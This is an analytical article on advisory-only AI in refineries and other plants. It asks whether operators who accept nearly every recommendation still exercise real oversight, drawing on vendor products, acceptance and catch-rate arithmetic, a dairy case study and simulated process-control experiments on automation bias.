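# When Operators Accept Nearly Every AI Recommendation: Advisory Systems as De Facto Control in Industrial Plants

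## Advisory-only AI in a plant and the question of routine acceptance

An advisory-only AI system in an industrial plant can recommend actions to the people who run the plant but cannot send commands to the plant's controllers. In a refinery, power station or waterworks, a person, usually a control room operator, remains between the software's output and the valves, pumps and burners. Vendors present this as a safeguard, because no recommendation takes effect until somebody carries it out. This safeguard seems weaker if the operator carries out almost every recommendation. The system may then have de facto control of the plant, even though a person formally makes each decision. Government agencies in seven countries addressed the wider subject in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). "Operational technology" means computer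 systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

### From a temperature reading to a fuel valve

Most control in a modern plant was automatic before anyone added AI. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute, describes the basic unit, the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, applies the correction to the process, and the sensor measures the result. Some loops repeat within milliseconds, others over minutes. Operators monitor the process on screens and can change the setpoints there.

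In this example, which uses invented numbers, a furnace heats crude oil on its way to a distillation column. The operator has set the outlet temperature at 360°C. When the sensor reads 358, the controller opens the fuel valve a little, and when it reads 362, the controller closes it a little. The operator chose the target temperature, but nobody decides on each valve movement.

Suppose the plant now adds an AI system that looks for better settings. It receives a copy of the furnace's readings, along with flows and pressures from neighbouring equipment and perhaps years of stored data. It calculates that 364°C would yield more of a valuable product and displays a recommendation on the operator's screen to raise the setpoint by four degrees. The operator can weigh this against things the software may have no data on, such as a maintenance crew near the burners or a tube that glowed too brightly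 on the morning round. She then enters 364, enters another number, or leaves the setpoint unchanged. If she enters 364, the controller adjusts the fuel valve until the sensor reads 364. The AI system receives the new readings, so its next recommendation is based on a plant state that its last one helped to create.

The controller responds to a setpoint of 364 in the same way whether the operator worked the number out or copied it. Some critical processes also have a separate safety system that acts when conditions become unsafe, regardless of where the setpoint came from.

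The operator in this example has write access, the technical ability to change a value, setting or program in the control system. The AI system is advisory-only because it has no write access. If it did, it could send 364 straight to the controller without the operator typing it. Vendors call this closed-loop operation, meaning that no person carries out the software's output. The term can mislead because control engineers and NIST use it in an older sense, for any loop with feedback. The furnace was already a closed loop in that sense before the AI was installed.

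### Advisory products in 2026

Honeywell, a large maker of control systems, sells an advisory product called Experion Operations Assistant, which it launched commercially in March 2026 after pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies (Honeywell, 2026). The software uses language models to analyse a site's past data and live readings, and warns operators of developing problems. The operators take any corrective action themselves. Honeywell claims that in the pilots the warnings came on average five to ten minutes before an alarm would have sounded. An earlier announcement (Honeywell, 2025) put the average at 12 minutes for five events at one unit of TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Neither announcement gives the number of false warnings or of disturbances that occurred without a warning, so the figures are little help in judging how far operators should trust the system's warnings.

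A fuller account comes from the customer. Thomas Klein, who works on process control at Port Arthur, described the pilot at Honeywell's 2026 user conference, according to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026). The unit is a delayed coker, which uses high heat to crack heavy residual oil into lighter products. The pilot covered four tasks:

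- Forecasting dips in steam pressure. A dip can trip a compressor and end in a shutdown and flaring, the burning-off of gas. Klein said the forecasts came 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, which gives operators longer to decide which non-critical equipment should lose its steam.
- Predicting the state of the coke drums, which the unit fills and empties in turn, and warning when they fall out of step.
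- Advising when to clear coke, a carbon deposit, from the heater's tubes.
- Suggesting responses to alarms at more than 300 points in the unit, drawing on past alarms, past responses and engineering diagrams. TotalEnergies' own specialists checked and approved this guidance.

Klein reported an accuracy of 75% for the drum predictions and about the same for the tube-cleaning predictions. If accuracy here means the share of predictions that came true, one in four was wrong. TotalEnergies did not keep the drum model because drum switching also depended on conditions the model did not cover, but Klein saw strong potential in the tube-cleaning model. He also said that operators had acted on at least two of the steam alerts. This shows that they used the tool, but without the total number of alerts they received, we can tell almost nothing about how readily they followed it.

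Emerson, a competitor, makes the Ovation control platform for power and water plants. Its Ovation Virtual Advisor uses manuals and system history to answer operators' questions in ordinary language. It also monitors the control system's computers for problems such as high memory use, lists possible causes and recommends remedies. Emerson's blog post *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) defends limiting AI to advice, arguing that taking control away from operators adds unnecessary risk.

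In July, Emerson (2026) announced five more tools, called Ovation AI Agents, for launch in the autumn. One works out why an automatic sequence, such as the start-up of a steam turbine, has stalled, and recommends a fix. Another ranks and summarises alarms when hundreds arrive at once. The other three look for deteriorating equipment, trace the causes of faults, and find badly tuned control loops for engineers to review. Emerson claims that in one early deployment, the sequence tool took seconds to find a fault that would have taken hours to find manually.

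Emerson also states that every recommendation goes through human operators, who keep full control. Yet the same announcement describes the agents as "taking action with human approval", which could mean either that the operator reads the advice and enters the change herself, or that she presses a button and the software enters it. The second design gives the software write access and relies on a rule inside the software to prevent changes before she clicks. It is not strictly advisory-only, even if the operator's shift feels much the same.

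In June, Honeywell (2026) also introduced Experion Cognition, a platform that makes automated decisions as well as recommendations, after a live demonstration at a Borouge petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. Honeywell's Russ Ford describes an AI agent there that found and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight. In *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, Ford (2026) treats the demonstration and the Operations Assistant as steps on a path from informing an operator to closed-loop operation, with each step providing evidence for the next. Other suppliers describe a similar order. Imubit, which sells AI for process plants, recommends an advisory period before the software writes any setpoints. An article in the *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) of PTQ, a refining trade magazine, describes controllers that start in advisory mode so that operators can compare the guidance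 with their own intuition.

For these suppliers, the advisory stage is partly a trial. A long run of accepted recommendations may become the argument for letting the system act without operator approval, so a plant manager needs to know what such a run proves.

### Acceptance, override and error

Acceptance means carrying out a recommendation. For example, the system recommends 364°C and the furnace operator enters 364. The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that operators carry out, and it needs a stated denominator. If the furnace system issues 200 recommendations in a month and operators carry out 196, the rate is 98% of all recommendations issued. The rate would differ if the plant counted only recommendations that somebody opened. An override is a decision to reject a recommendation, change it, or do something else, as when the operator enters 362 because one tube is running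 hot.

The psychologist Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, defines two kinds of error that people make with an automated aid. A commission error happens when someone follows the aid's directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. For example, the furnace's outlet sensor has drifted and reads ten degrees low, and the operator raises the setpoint because the system recommended it, even though a second instrument shows the true temperature. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it. For example, a feed pump slowly loses pressure, no warning appears, and the operator does not look at the trend. Omission errors do not affect the acceptance rate, because there was no recommendation to accept.

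Automation bias, complacency and approval fatigue are tendencies that can produce these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over other information, including information that contradicts it. An operator shows it if she believes the assistant's report that the steam supply is stable even though the gauge beside it shows the pressure falling. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant. An operator who used to compare each recommendation with the furnace's tube temperatures, but after several months no longer opens that display, has become complacent. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental studies and found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Operators in a busy control room work under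 these conditions.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from approving many mostly harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term in discussing an AI programming tool. Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the tool's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. A plant equivalent would be a night-shift operator who confirms the forty-first small setpoint change as quickly as the previous forty.

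### What the boundary adds

If operators carry out nearly every recommendation, what does the advisory-only boundary prevent that direct write access would allow? Two identical furnaces could use the same AI system, with an operator entering the changes in one and software writing them in the other. Whenever the operator accepts a recommendation unchanged, both furnaces reach the same temperature, though hers gets there slightly later. Her judgement of the advice therefore protects the plant only when she overrides a recommendation. The boundary may also block actions that the software could take with write access but would never display as recommendations. That protection does not depend on her judgement.

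One view holds that the operator remains a real check. Acceptance is high because the advice is good, as an experienced colleague's usually is, and keeping the system advisory matters on the few occasions when she refuses. She may know things that the model does not. The drum model at Port Arthur fell short for that kind of reason, and Ford grants that a recommendation from isolated data can be technically correct but inappropriate for the actual conditions. A warning that arrives ten minutes early also gives her time to check a second instrument. Acceptance doesn't have to mean deference, either. If an operator was already about to raise the temperature when the system recommended it, her action counts as an acceptance even though she made the decision herself.

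The opposing view is that the operator has become part of the AI's chain of command and merely enters its instructions. Supporters can cite Klein's report that the alarm guidance was of high value to new operators, who have the least experience to judge it by. They can also cite Emerson's alarm tool, which is meant for moments when hundreds of alerts arrive together and operators have the least time to check its advice. The tool also picks out the alarms that deserve attention first, so the advice and much of the evidence for judging it come from the same software. An operator in that position may seldom find grounds to refuse the advice, despite keeping full formal power to do so.

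Both sides can agree on the acceptance rate and still disagree about what happens when the advice is wrong, because the rate does not isolate those cases. Suppose two plants each carry out 196 of 200 recommendations, and four of the 200 are wrong in each plant. In the first plant, operators refuse exactly those four. In the second, they carry out all four wrong recommendations and refuse four sound ones, perhaps because a shift is ending. Both plants report a 98% acceptance rate, but the advisory boundary stopped every wrong recommendation in the first and none in the second. Software with write access would have done slightly better than the second plant's operators, since it would also have carried out the four sound recommendations they refused. A low acceptance rate would be no easier to interpret, because operators can ignore a system without examining its recommendations. The plants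 differ in their catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that operators stop. Calculating it requires first establishing which recommendations were wrong.

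## How much of the decision is left to an operator who usually accepts

### What the arithmetic allows

An acceptance rate mixes two rates that a plant manager would rather know separately: how often operators carry out right recommendations, and how often they carry out wrong ones. Call these a_right and a_wrong, and let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong. The overall acceptance rate is then

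A = (1 − e) × a_right + e × a_wrong

and the catch rate is c = 1 − a_wrong. Because e is usually small, a_wrong has little weight in the total. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, a fall in the catch rate from 100% to zero raises A by only two percentage points.

Suppose two operators review the same 1,000 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong. The first rejects exactly those 20, so her catch rate is 100%. The second rejects 20 at random, perhaps to look attentive. Since one recommendation in fifty is wrong, she stops 0.4 wrong ones on average and lets the other 19.6 through to the process, a catch rate of 2%. Both operators accept 98%, like the two plants compared earlier, so you can't tell from their acceptance rates which one is catching errors. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, describes the same difficulty in telling a reviewed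 result from a rubber-stamped one.

A very high acceptance rate does put a ceiling on the catch rate, because an operator cannot catch more wrong recommendations than she rejects. Her rejections make up 1 − A of the total. The errors she catches make up e × c of the total, and they are all among her rejections. So e × c can be at most 1 − A, which gives

c ≤ (1 − A) / e

If an operator accepts 99.5% of recommendations and the error rate e is 2%, she rejects five in every 1,000 while 20 are wrong, so she catches at most 25% of the errors. At 98% acceptance, she rejects 20 and could catch them all. In either case she might catch none, since all her rejections could be of sound advice. A high acceptance rate can therefore prove that operators miss most errors, but not that they catch any. Calculating the maximum catch rate also requires an estimate of e, which the plant can't get from the acceptance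 log and must find another way, such as through seeded tests or a later review of outcomes.

By the same reasoning, the share of recommendations an operator rejects limits how much she can change the results, for better or worse. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their final decisions are all right if they override only its errors, but only one in three is right if they override only its correct advice. The range of possible accuracy narrows as acceptance rises, and at full acceptance the people are as accurate as the AI. Suppose each of the 1,000 recommendations above is a choice between two actions, one of them right. An operator who rejects 20 could remove all 20 errors or double them to 40. If she rejects five, between 15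 and 25 errors remain.

Overall results can improve even when the catch rate falls. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI that used photographs and technical specifications and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw what it had concluded from each source. Those who saw the separate conclusions followed right advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). Using the formula, this means acceptance rose from about 67% to 72%, and the share of right decisions from about 63% to 65%.

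That gain in accuracy was small enough to be chance. A gain is plausible, though, because the AI was more accurate than the average participant, so following it more often would help even though people had become worse at spotting its mistakes. Schoeffer et al., in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, had already shown mathematically that blind acceptance can raise accuracy, and Mishra and colleagues call this the "blind-adherence paradox". A plant manager who looked only at yield or energy use could credit operators with careful checking when they had only become more likely to accept a good system's recommendations.

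### When the operator would have done the same anyway

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when her own judgement differs from its recommendation. This definition leaves out cases in which she had already reached the same conclusion as the AI.

Two operators with identical acceptance rates can differ in their reliance, the share of disagreements with the system in which they give way. Suppose an experienced operator would have chosen differently from the system in 50 cases out of 1,000 and gives way in 30 of them, while a newer colleague would have chosen differently in 500 and gives way in 480. Each accepts 980 recommendations, but the experienced operator's reliance is 60% and the newer one's is 96%, so the system has far more de facto control over what the newer operator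 does.

Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways of losing value. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or she may follow it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. They call the loss from the second discrimination loss. They measure it by comparing her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI just as often but overrides it where her own judgement has the greatest advantage. If the careful operator and the random one from the earlier example disagree with the system equally often, the whole difference between their results is discrimination loss.

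This data is hard to collect in a plant. An experimenter can ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, but few control rooms would have a record of what an operator planned to do before the recommendation appeared. Asking operators every time would slow the work that the system is meant to speed up.

### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of responsibility that needs no record of the operator's private opinion. They define responsibility as her causal share in what gets done, not as moral or legal blame. The measure uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable something is. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a coin that always lands heads has zero.

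Let Y be the system's recommendation and X the operator's action. H(X) is the entropy of her actions for an observer who cannot see the recommendations. H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once the observer knows the recommendation. The operator's responsibility is

H(X|Y) / H(X)

If she always does what the system recommends, an observer who knows the recommendation can predict her action perfectly, and the measure is zero. If her actions bear no relation to the recommendations, knowing them is no help, and the measure is one. (Written out, H(X|Y) is H(X,Y) − H(Y), the entropy of the pair minus that of the recommendation. Two later papers that apply the measure subtract H(X) by mistake.)

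Suppose the furnace system recommends "raise" half the time and "hold" the other half, and the operator follows 98% of each. H(X) is one bit and H(X|Y) is about 0.14 bits, so her responsibility is 14%. At 99.5% acceptance, it falls below 5%.

The 14% would be the same whether she rejected the incorrect recommendations or rejected recommendations at random, provided that the incorrect ones were spread evenly between "raise" and "hold". An operator who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would score 100%. Douer and Meyer assume that whatever the system's output doesn't explain is the human's contribution, so a slip of the finger counts the same as an expert objection. The score can therefore show that an operator has little influence, but a high score is not evidence that her influence helps.

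Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students play quality inspectors who accepted or rejected items according to the length of a rectangle on a screen. A red or green light gave an automated verdict on each item. For half the students, the lengths of good and defective items overlapped heavily, so their own judgement was poor. When these students had an accurate light, the best strategy would have given them 12% of the responsibility for the decision. They averaged 46% because they trusted their own judgement too much. They distinguished good items from defective ones less well than the light did, and would have done better to copy it every time.

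### A dairy where complying was always cheaper

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel that keeps milk in 30 tanks. When a tank's sensor detects no milk, an alert appears in the control room and the operator presses a button that starts an automatic flush with detergent. Occasionally a short circuit makes a sensor report a full tank as empty. If the operator flushes that tank, the detergent ruins the milk, and about five minutes later green product comes out on the production line. The alert is much simpler than an AI recommendation, but in both cases nothing happens until the operator acts.

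The plant produces roughly 4,000 of these alerts a month, and on average one is false, so an alert is right 99.975% of the time. The operators estimated that they could tell whether a tank held milk with about 90% accuracy, mainly by remembering when they had last filled it. Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average. To check a tank, the operator has to leave the control room for about 15 minutes and climb a ladder. If the tank is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

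Suppose an alert appears and the operator suspects that the tank is full. Checking may seem the obvious thing to do, given that a mistake costs almost seven times as much as a wasted trip. But true alerts are so common that most of her suspicions will be wrong:

| In 4,000 alerts | Operator suspects the tank is full | Operator believes it is empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank is empty (true alert) | 399.9 | 3,599.1 | 3,999 |
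| Tank is full (false alert) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

Even when the operator is suspicious of the alert, the chance that the tank is empty is 99.775%. Checking has an expected cost of about 748 shekels (0.99775 × 750), while flushing has an expected cost of about 11 shekels (0.00225 × 5,040). The case for flushing is even stronger when she agrees with the alert. Checking every time she was suspicious would take about 100 hours a month on ladders and cost about 300,000 shekels, to save about 4,500.

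An operator who wants to minimise expected costs should therefore comply with every alert. Her action then depends entirely on the alert, so H(X|Y) and her responsibility are both zero. Her acceptance rate is 100% and her catch rate is zero, although she has not been careless.

On the study's figures, a suspicious operator would make about 444 needless trips, at 750 shekels each, for every full tank she found. At that cost, checking would be worthwhile only if flushing a full tank lost more than roughly 330,000 shekels, about 66 times the actual loss. For an operator with no suspicion, the loss would have to exceed 27 million shekels. At the actual loss, a suspicion would justify a check that cost less than about 11 shekels, or some 14 seconds of lost production, which a second level gauge on the same screen might allow. At the current cost and loss, she would have to judge tanks correctly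 more than 99.8% of the time for a check to be justified. All these figures assume that her memory and the sensor go wrong independently.

### Who got the blame

Douer and colleagues also asked five people at the dairy (a control room operator, a shift supervisor, a production line worker, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer) to judge an operator in three imagined incidents. The researchers call the answers anecdotal because they asked only one person in each role.

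In the first incident, the operator complied with a false alert during a busy morning and the factory lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control room operator thought complying was mostly correct and assigned little responsibility for the loss, because the alerts are so reliable and so many arrive every day. The supervisor, the two managers and the production line worker thought it was wrong and held the operator fully or almost fully responsible. In the second incident, the loss was 2,000 shekels, and the operator had better reason to believe the alert because several hours had passed since the tank was filled. The supervisor and the two managers assigned only partial responsibility this time, while the production line worker still assigned full responsibility.

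In the third incident, the operator doubted an alert, went to check, and found the tank empty. By the researchers' calculation, checking was the wrong decision and cost 750 shekels. Most of the five approved of it, though three of them still held the operator responsible for the delay. The quality assurance manager said she always prefers to check if there is any doubt.

Douer and colleagues conclude that managers may unjustly blame operators who were right to trust the automation. That conclusion seems too quick for the first incident. The shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier and was away from the control room, and he argued that the operator should have called him. A tank lasts about four hours on average, so his memory was far better evidence than the general 90% figure, and calling him would have been much easier than climbing. The cost calculation leaves out the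 option of calling. The managers may have been swayed by the size of the loss, but they had a reasonable point about how the operator could have checked.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a study of public attitudes, offers some support for the broader pattern outside the factory. Participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash.

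A fairer test would judge the decision separately from its outcome. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two measures for a single event: how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and how reasonable her action was given everything she knew. In their example, a warning system detects a problem, but the person's own observation strongly suggests there isn't one. Together, the warning and her observation imply only an 8% chance that the problem is real. She ignores the warning, the problem turns out to be real, and she suffers a loss. Her decision still gets the full mark for reasonableness. This corrects the weakness of the entropy measure, under which a person gets credit for any deviation from the system's advice, good or bad. To apply the new measures, an investigator has to reconstruct what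 the person knew at the time and how likely each outcome was.

### When it is rational to accept nearly everything

The dairy calculation also applies to other plants. Let p be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, given everything the operator knows when she sees it. If p is small, checking is worthwhile roughly when p times the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation exceeds the cost of a needless check. Accepting nearly every recommendation is rational when almost none pass that test, either because errors do little damage or because they are so rare and so hard for the operator to recognise that looking for them costs more than it saves. The dairy meets both conditions. It also has quick feedback, since a mistake turns the milk green within minutes and everybody learns how often the alerts fail.

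The same policy can be dangerous when the loss is usually small but occasionally enormous. Suppose that one false alert in a hundred at the dairy instead led to a loss of 40 million shekels, perhaps because contaminated cheese reached the shops. The average loss would be about 405,000 shekels, enough to make checking worthwhile whenever the operator was suspicious. But with one false alert a month, a 40-million-shekel loss would occur only about once in eight years. An operator could work there for years, see only the 5,000-shekel mistakes, and reasonably conclude that checking was a waste of time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm the steps of an AI agent, measures losses only in time and acknowledges that irreversible errors would need a separate term.

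A second danger is that the error rate can change without the operator noticing. If a bad batch of sensors made false alerts a hundred times more common, an operator at the dairy who suspected it ought to start checking, even at the present costs. An operator who complies with every alert would find out only from the ruined milk. In the furnace, overheated tubes might show no damage until the next inspection, and by then the operator could have accepted hundreds of bad setpoints. *When Should Users Check?* suggests that as errors become rarer, the purpose of checking shifts from catching them to keeping people's trust in line with the system's actual performance. On that view, an occasional check can be worthwhile even if it costs more than it saves that day.

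Trusting an AI too much also does more harm than trusting it too little. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who decides how long to check an AI's output based on how often she thinks it is wrong. If she underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, her extra loss is m − 1 − ln m in the model's units. This is 6.7 for a factor of ten, whereas overestimating by the same factor loses only 1.4, because she wastes time but lets fewer errors through. The figures depend on the model's assumption about how quickly checking finds errors. The case for erring towards suspicion is strongest where a single missed error can do great harm.

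Sometimes the person who saves time by accepting a recommendation also doesn't bear the loss if it is wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), writing about software, observes that shallow review becomes a rational response when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for a reviewer who means to be careful. Near the end of a shift, an operator can easily notice the fifteen minutes a check would take, but the damage from a wrong setpoint may appear on someone else's shift or outside the plant.

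The hardest case is an operator who cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones. If the system is usually right, overriding it will on average make things worse, however much is at stake. Accepting everything is then the best she can do, but her approval stops no errors. If a wrong recommendation could burst a furnace tube, the plant needs either an independent measurement that is practical for her to consult or protection that works without her judgement, such as an automatic shutdown.

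## Why operators follow wrong advice: experiments in simulated process control

An operator can catch wrong advice only if she has an independent way to judge it. In a series of experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology, every participant could confirm or refute a computer's diagnosis by opening readings a few mouse clicks away. The researchers had trained them to interpret those readings and warned them that the computer could be wrong. Many participants followed a false diagnosis anyway. The software logged which readings each person opened before deciding, which gives some direct evidence of why.

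### AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support plant

The simulation, called AutoCAMS, represents a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems normally run automatically, keeping oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other conditions within target ranges. Occasionally a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor fails. The operator must then find the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which she controls the affected subsystem by hand. If she chose the wrong repair, the fault remains and she has to try again.

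When the automated aid detects a fault, an alarm comes on and the operator sees a diagnosis, in most versions with a list of actions to take. She can check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the past few minutes, but she has to click on each reading, and it disappears after ten seconds. The clicks are logged, so if the aid diagnoses a blocked valve, researchers can see whether she checked the flow through that valve before ordering the repair. The clicking is artificial, because real control rooms keep many readings permanently on display.

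The operator also has two side tasks, recording a reading every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appears, so checking the aid competes with other work.

### A false diagnosis after eleven correct ones

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey describe an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded from the analysis for not following the instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults manually, and learned to use the diagnostic aid on another day. During the training with the aid, it failed to report two of the ten faults for half of the students, and reported and diagnosed all ten correctly for the other half.

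Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid diagnosed 11 of them correctly, gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and displayed a false diagnosis for the last.

Seventeen of the 23 students (74%) ordered the wrong repair, for a catch rate of 26%. If all 23 accepted the eleven correct diagnoses, the overall acceptance rate was about 98%.

About 80% of those who followed the false diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The rest, three or four people, had opened all the readings that proved it wrong and still ordered the repair.

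How thoroughly students checked the aid's earlier diagnoses predicted whether they would follow the false one. Bahner and colleagues scored each student on the share of relevant readings he or she opened before ordering a repair. Over the first nine faults, students who later followed the false diagnosis averaged 0.49, and those who detected it averaged 0.89. The aid was right about all nine faults, so an acceptance log from that period would have shown little or no difference between the two groups.

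Bahner and colleagues used missed alarms, faults that the aid did not report, to test for omission errors. They counted an error whenever a student failed to notice the fault before a reading left its target range. At the first missed alarm, 80% of the students who had only seen the aid work correctly made this error, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. These percentages are consistent with 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. By the second missed alarm, the rates were close, at 22.2% and 18.2%, presumably because everyone had now seen the aid miss a fault.

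Experiencing missed alarms also made students more watchful when no alarm was showing. In the two minutes before a fault, these students opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others. But they checked the aid's diagnoses, which were displayed beside the alarm, no more thoroughly, and they followed the false one about as often as the others did. Products such as those at Port Arthur combine warnings with suggested responses, and an operator there who knows that the warnings miss some events might still accept the suggestions unchecked.

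### Entering the action or confirming it

In the first of two experiments reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested whether operators think harder when they have to carry out a recommended action themselves than when they press a button that lets the software do it. The participants were 56 engineering students in four groups of 14.

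One group worked without an aid. A second group's aid displayed only a diagnosis. A third group's aid also listed recommended actions, which the operator had to carry out by hand. The fourth group's aid displayed the same information but carried out the actions itself once the operator confirmed them. Emerson's new agents may work like the fourth group's aid.

The students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. The aids were available only in the middle three blocks and diagnosed all 18 of those faults correctly. At the end of the fourth block an extra fault occurred, and all three aids displayed a false diagnosis.

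| Aid | Who carries out the actions | Students who misdiagnosed the extra fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | Operator | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |
| Diagnosis only | Operator | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | Operator | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis and actions, executed on confirmation | Software | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

Participants made slightly more commission errors with advice alone than with automation that acted once confirmed, though the differences between the aids were well within what chance could produce. The groups were too small to show that the designs are equally safe. With 14 people in each, a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction would be compatible with these results. But the results don't support the idea that operators catch more wrong advice because they have to enter the action themselves.

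Carrying out the actions by hand did have other benefits. Students with the confirm-and-execute aid took 20.9 seconds on average to order the correct repair, against about 28 seconds for the other two aided groups, though all three had the same diagnosis to check. Fully checking the diagnosis of the most complex faults meant opening readings and also intervening in the system to see how it responded, and students with the confirm-and-execute aid were more likely to skip those interventions. They also got less practice. When the researchers withdrew the aids for the final block, the confirm-and-execute group controlled the oxygen level slightly worse than at the start, while the students who had been carrying out the actions themselves controlled it better.

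Earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues review don't settle the matter. In two of them, one with pilots, wrong advice did more damage when the aid recommended a specific decision than when it only supplied information. That suggests a recommendation may be riskier than a diagnosis, but it doesn't show that confirming an action is riskier than entering it. A third study used an earlier version of AutoCAMS and found that people checked more when the aid would act automatically unless they vetoed it. But the aid always waited a fixed time before acting, so operators gained nothing by deciding quickly.

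All of these designs kept the operator. If the software in the 2012 experiment had acted without confirmation, it would have carried out the wrong repair in all 42 cases. The aided students stopped it in 24 of them (57%). Requiring a person to approve each action was therefore a real but unreliable safeguard in this simulation, and it worked about as well with a confirm button as with manual entry.

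The aids also prevented more errors than they caused. When the aid was right, students who had it were almost always correct, while students without one diagnosed about 91% of the same faults correctly. If operators continue to miss 43% of the aid's errors, the aid reduces the number of wrong diagnoses as long as it is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. In this experiment it was wrong once in 19 faults. A plant manager could reasonably want such an aid while knowing that operators will miss many of its mistakes. The aid would need to be right more often if its mistakes were more dangerous than the operators' own.

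### Checking everything and missing it

Eleven of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis in the first 2012 experiment had opened every reading they needed, which was the experiment's most surprising result.

This proportion is much higher than the 20% in the 2008 experiment, and part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted. Manzey and colleagues based the count of eleven on the readings that were strictly necessary for a check, a smaller set than those that were useful for one. As the session went on, students opened fewer of the merely useful readings but kept opening about 93% of the necessary ones. They seem to have learned an efficient checking routine, though it did not always keep them from following wrong advice.

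While the aid was right, the students who would later detect the false diagnosis and those who would later follow it spent the same time on each reading. When the false diagnosis appeared, the first group slowed down sharply, as people do when something does not fit, while the second group continued at their usual pace. This suggests that the second group had not noticed the contradiction, since noticing it would probably have slowed them down too, even if they then decided to trust the aid.

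Manzey and colleagues designed a second experiment to find out what such people had seen. All 88 participants were engineering students who used the confirm-and-execute aid. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report on the same group by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, says the students first had to pass a 45-minute test of their fault-finding skills. At the end of the session, the aid displayed a false diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped, and the researchers asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had checked, and how the critical readings related to each other.

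Eleven students followed the false diagnosis, by three different routes:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid were right. It was actually much lower.
- One had opened them all, could report that they contradicted the aid, and followed it anyway. He could not give a clear reason.

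The researchers call the second route "looking-but-not-seeing". Poor recall was much more common among the misled students than among the 77 who rejected the false diagnosis, of whom only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. But the numbers are very small, and some of the misled students may have seen the true nitrogen flow and then remembered the value that fitted the diagnosis they had just accepted. If the looking-but-not-seeing explanation is right, only one of the eleven knowingly put the aid's advice ahead of contrary evidence.

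A plant that plans to audit its operators' checks can use its control software to record whether an operator opened a temperature trend before accepting a recommendation. By that standard, the eleven students in the first experiment who opened every necessary reading would have had perfect records. The time spent on a reading may be a little more informative, but only if it is compared with how long the same operator usually takes.

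### Experience, trust and attention

The second experiment also varied the students' experience of the aid. Half of them saw it make a false diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, some students then received five correct diagnoses before the final false one, and others received 20.

| Experience before the final false diagnosis | Followed it after 5 correct diagnoses | Followed it after 20 correct diagnoses |
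|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

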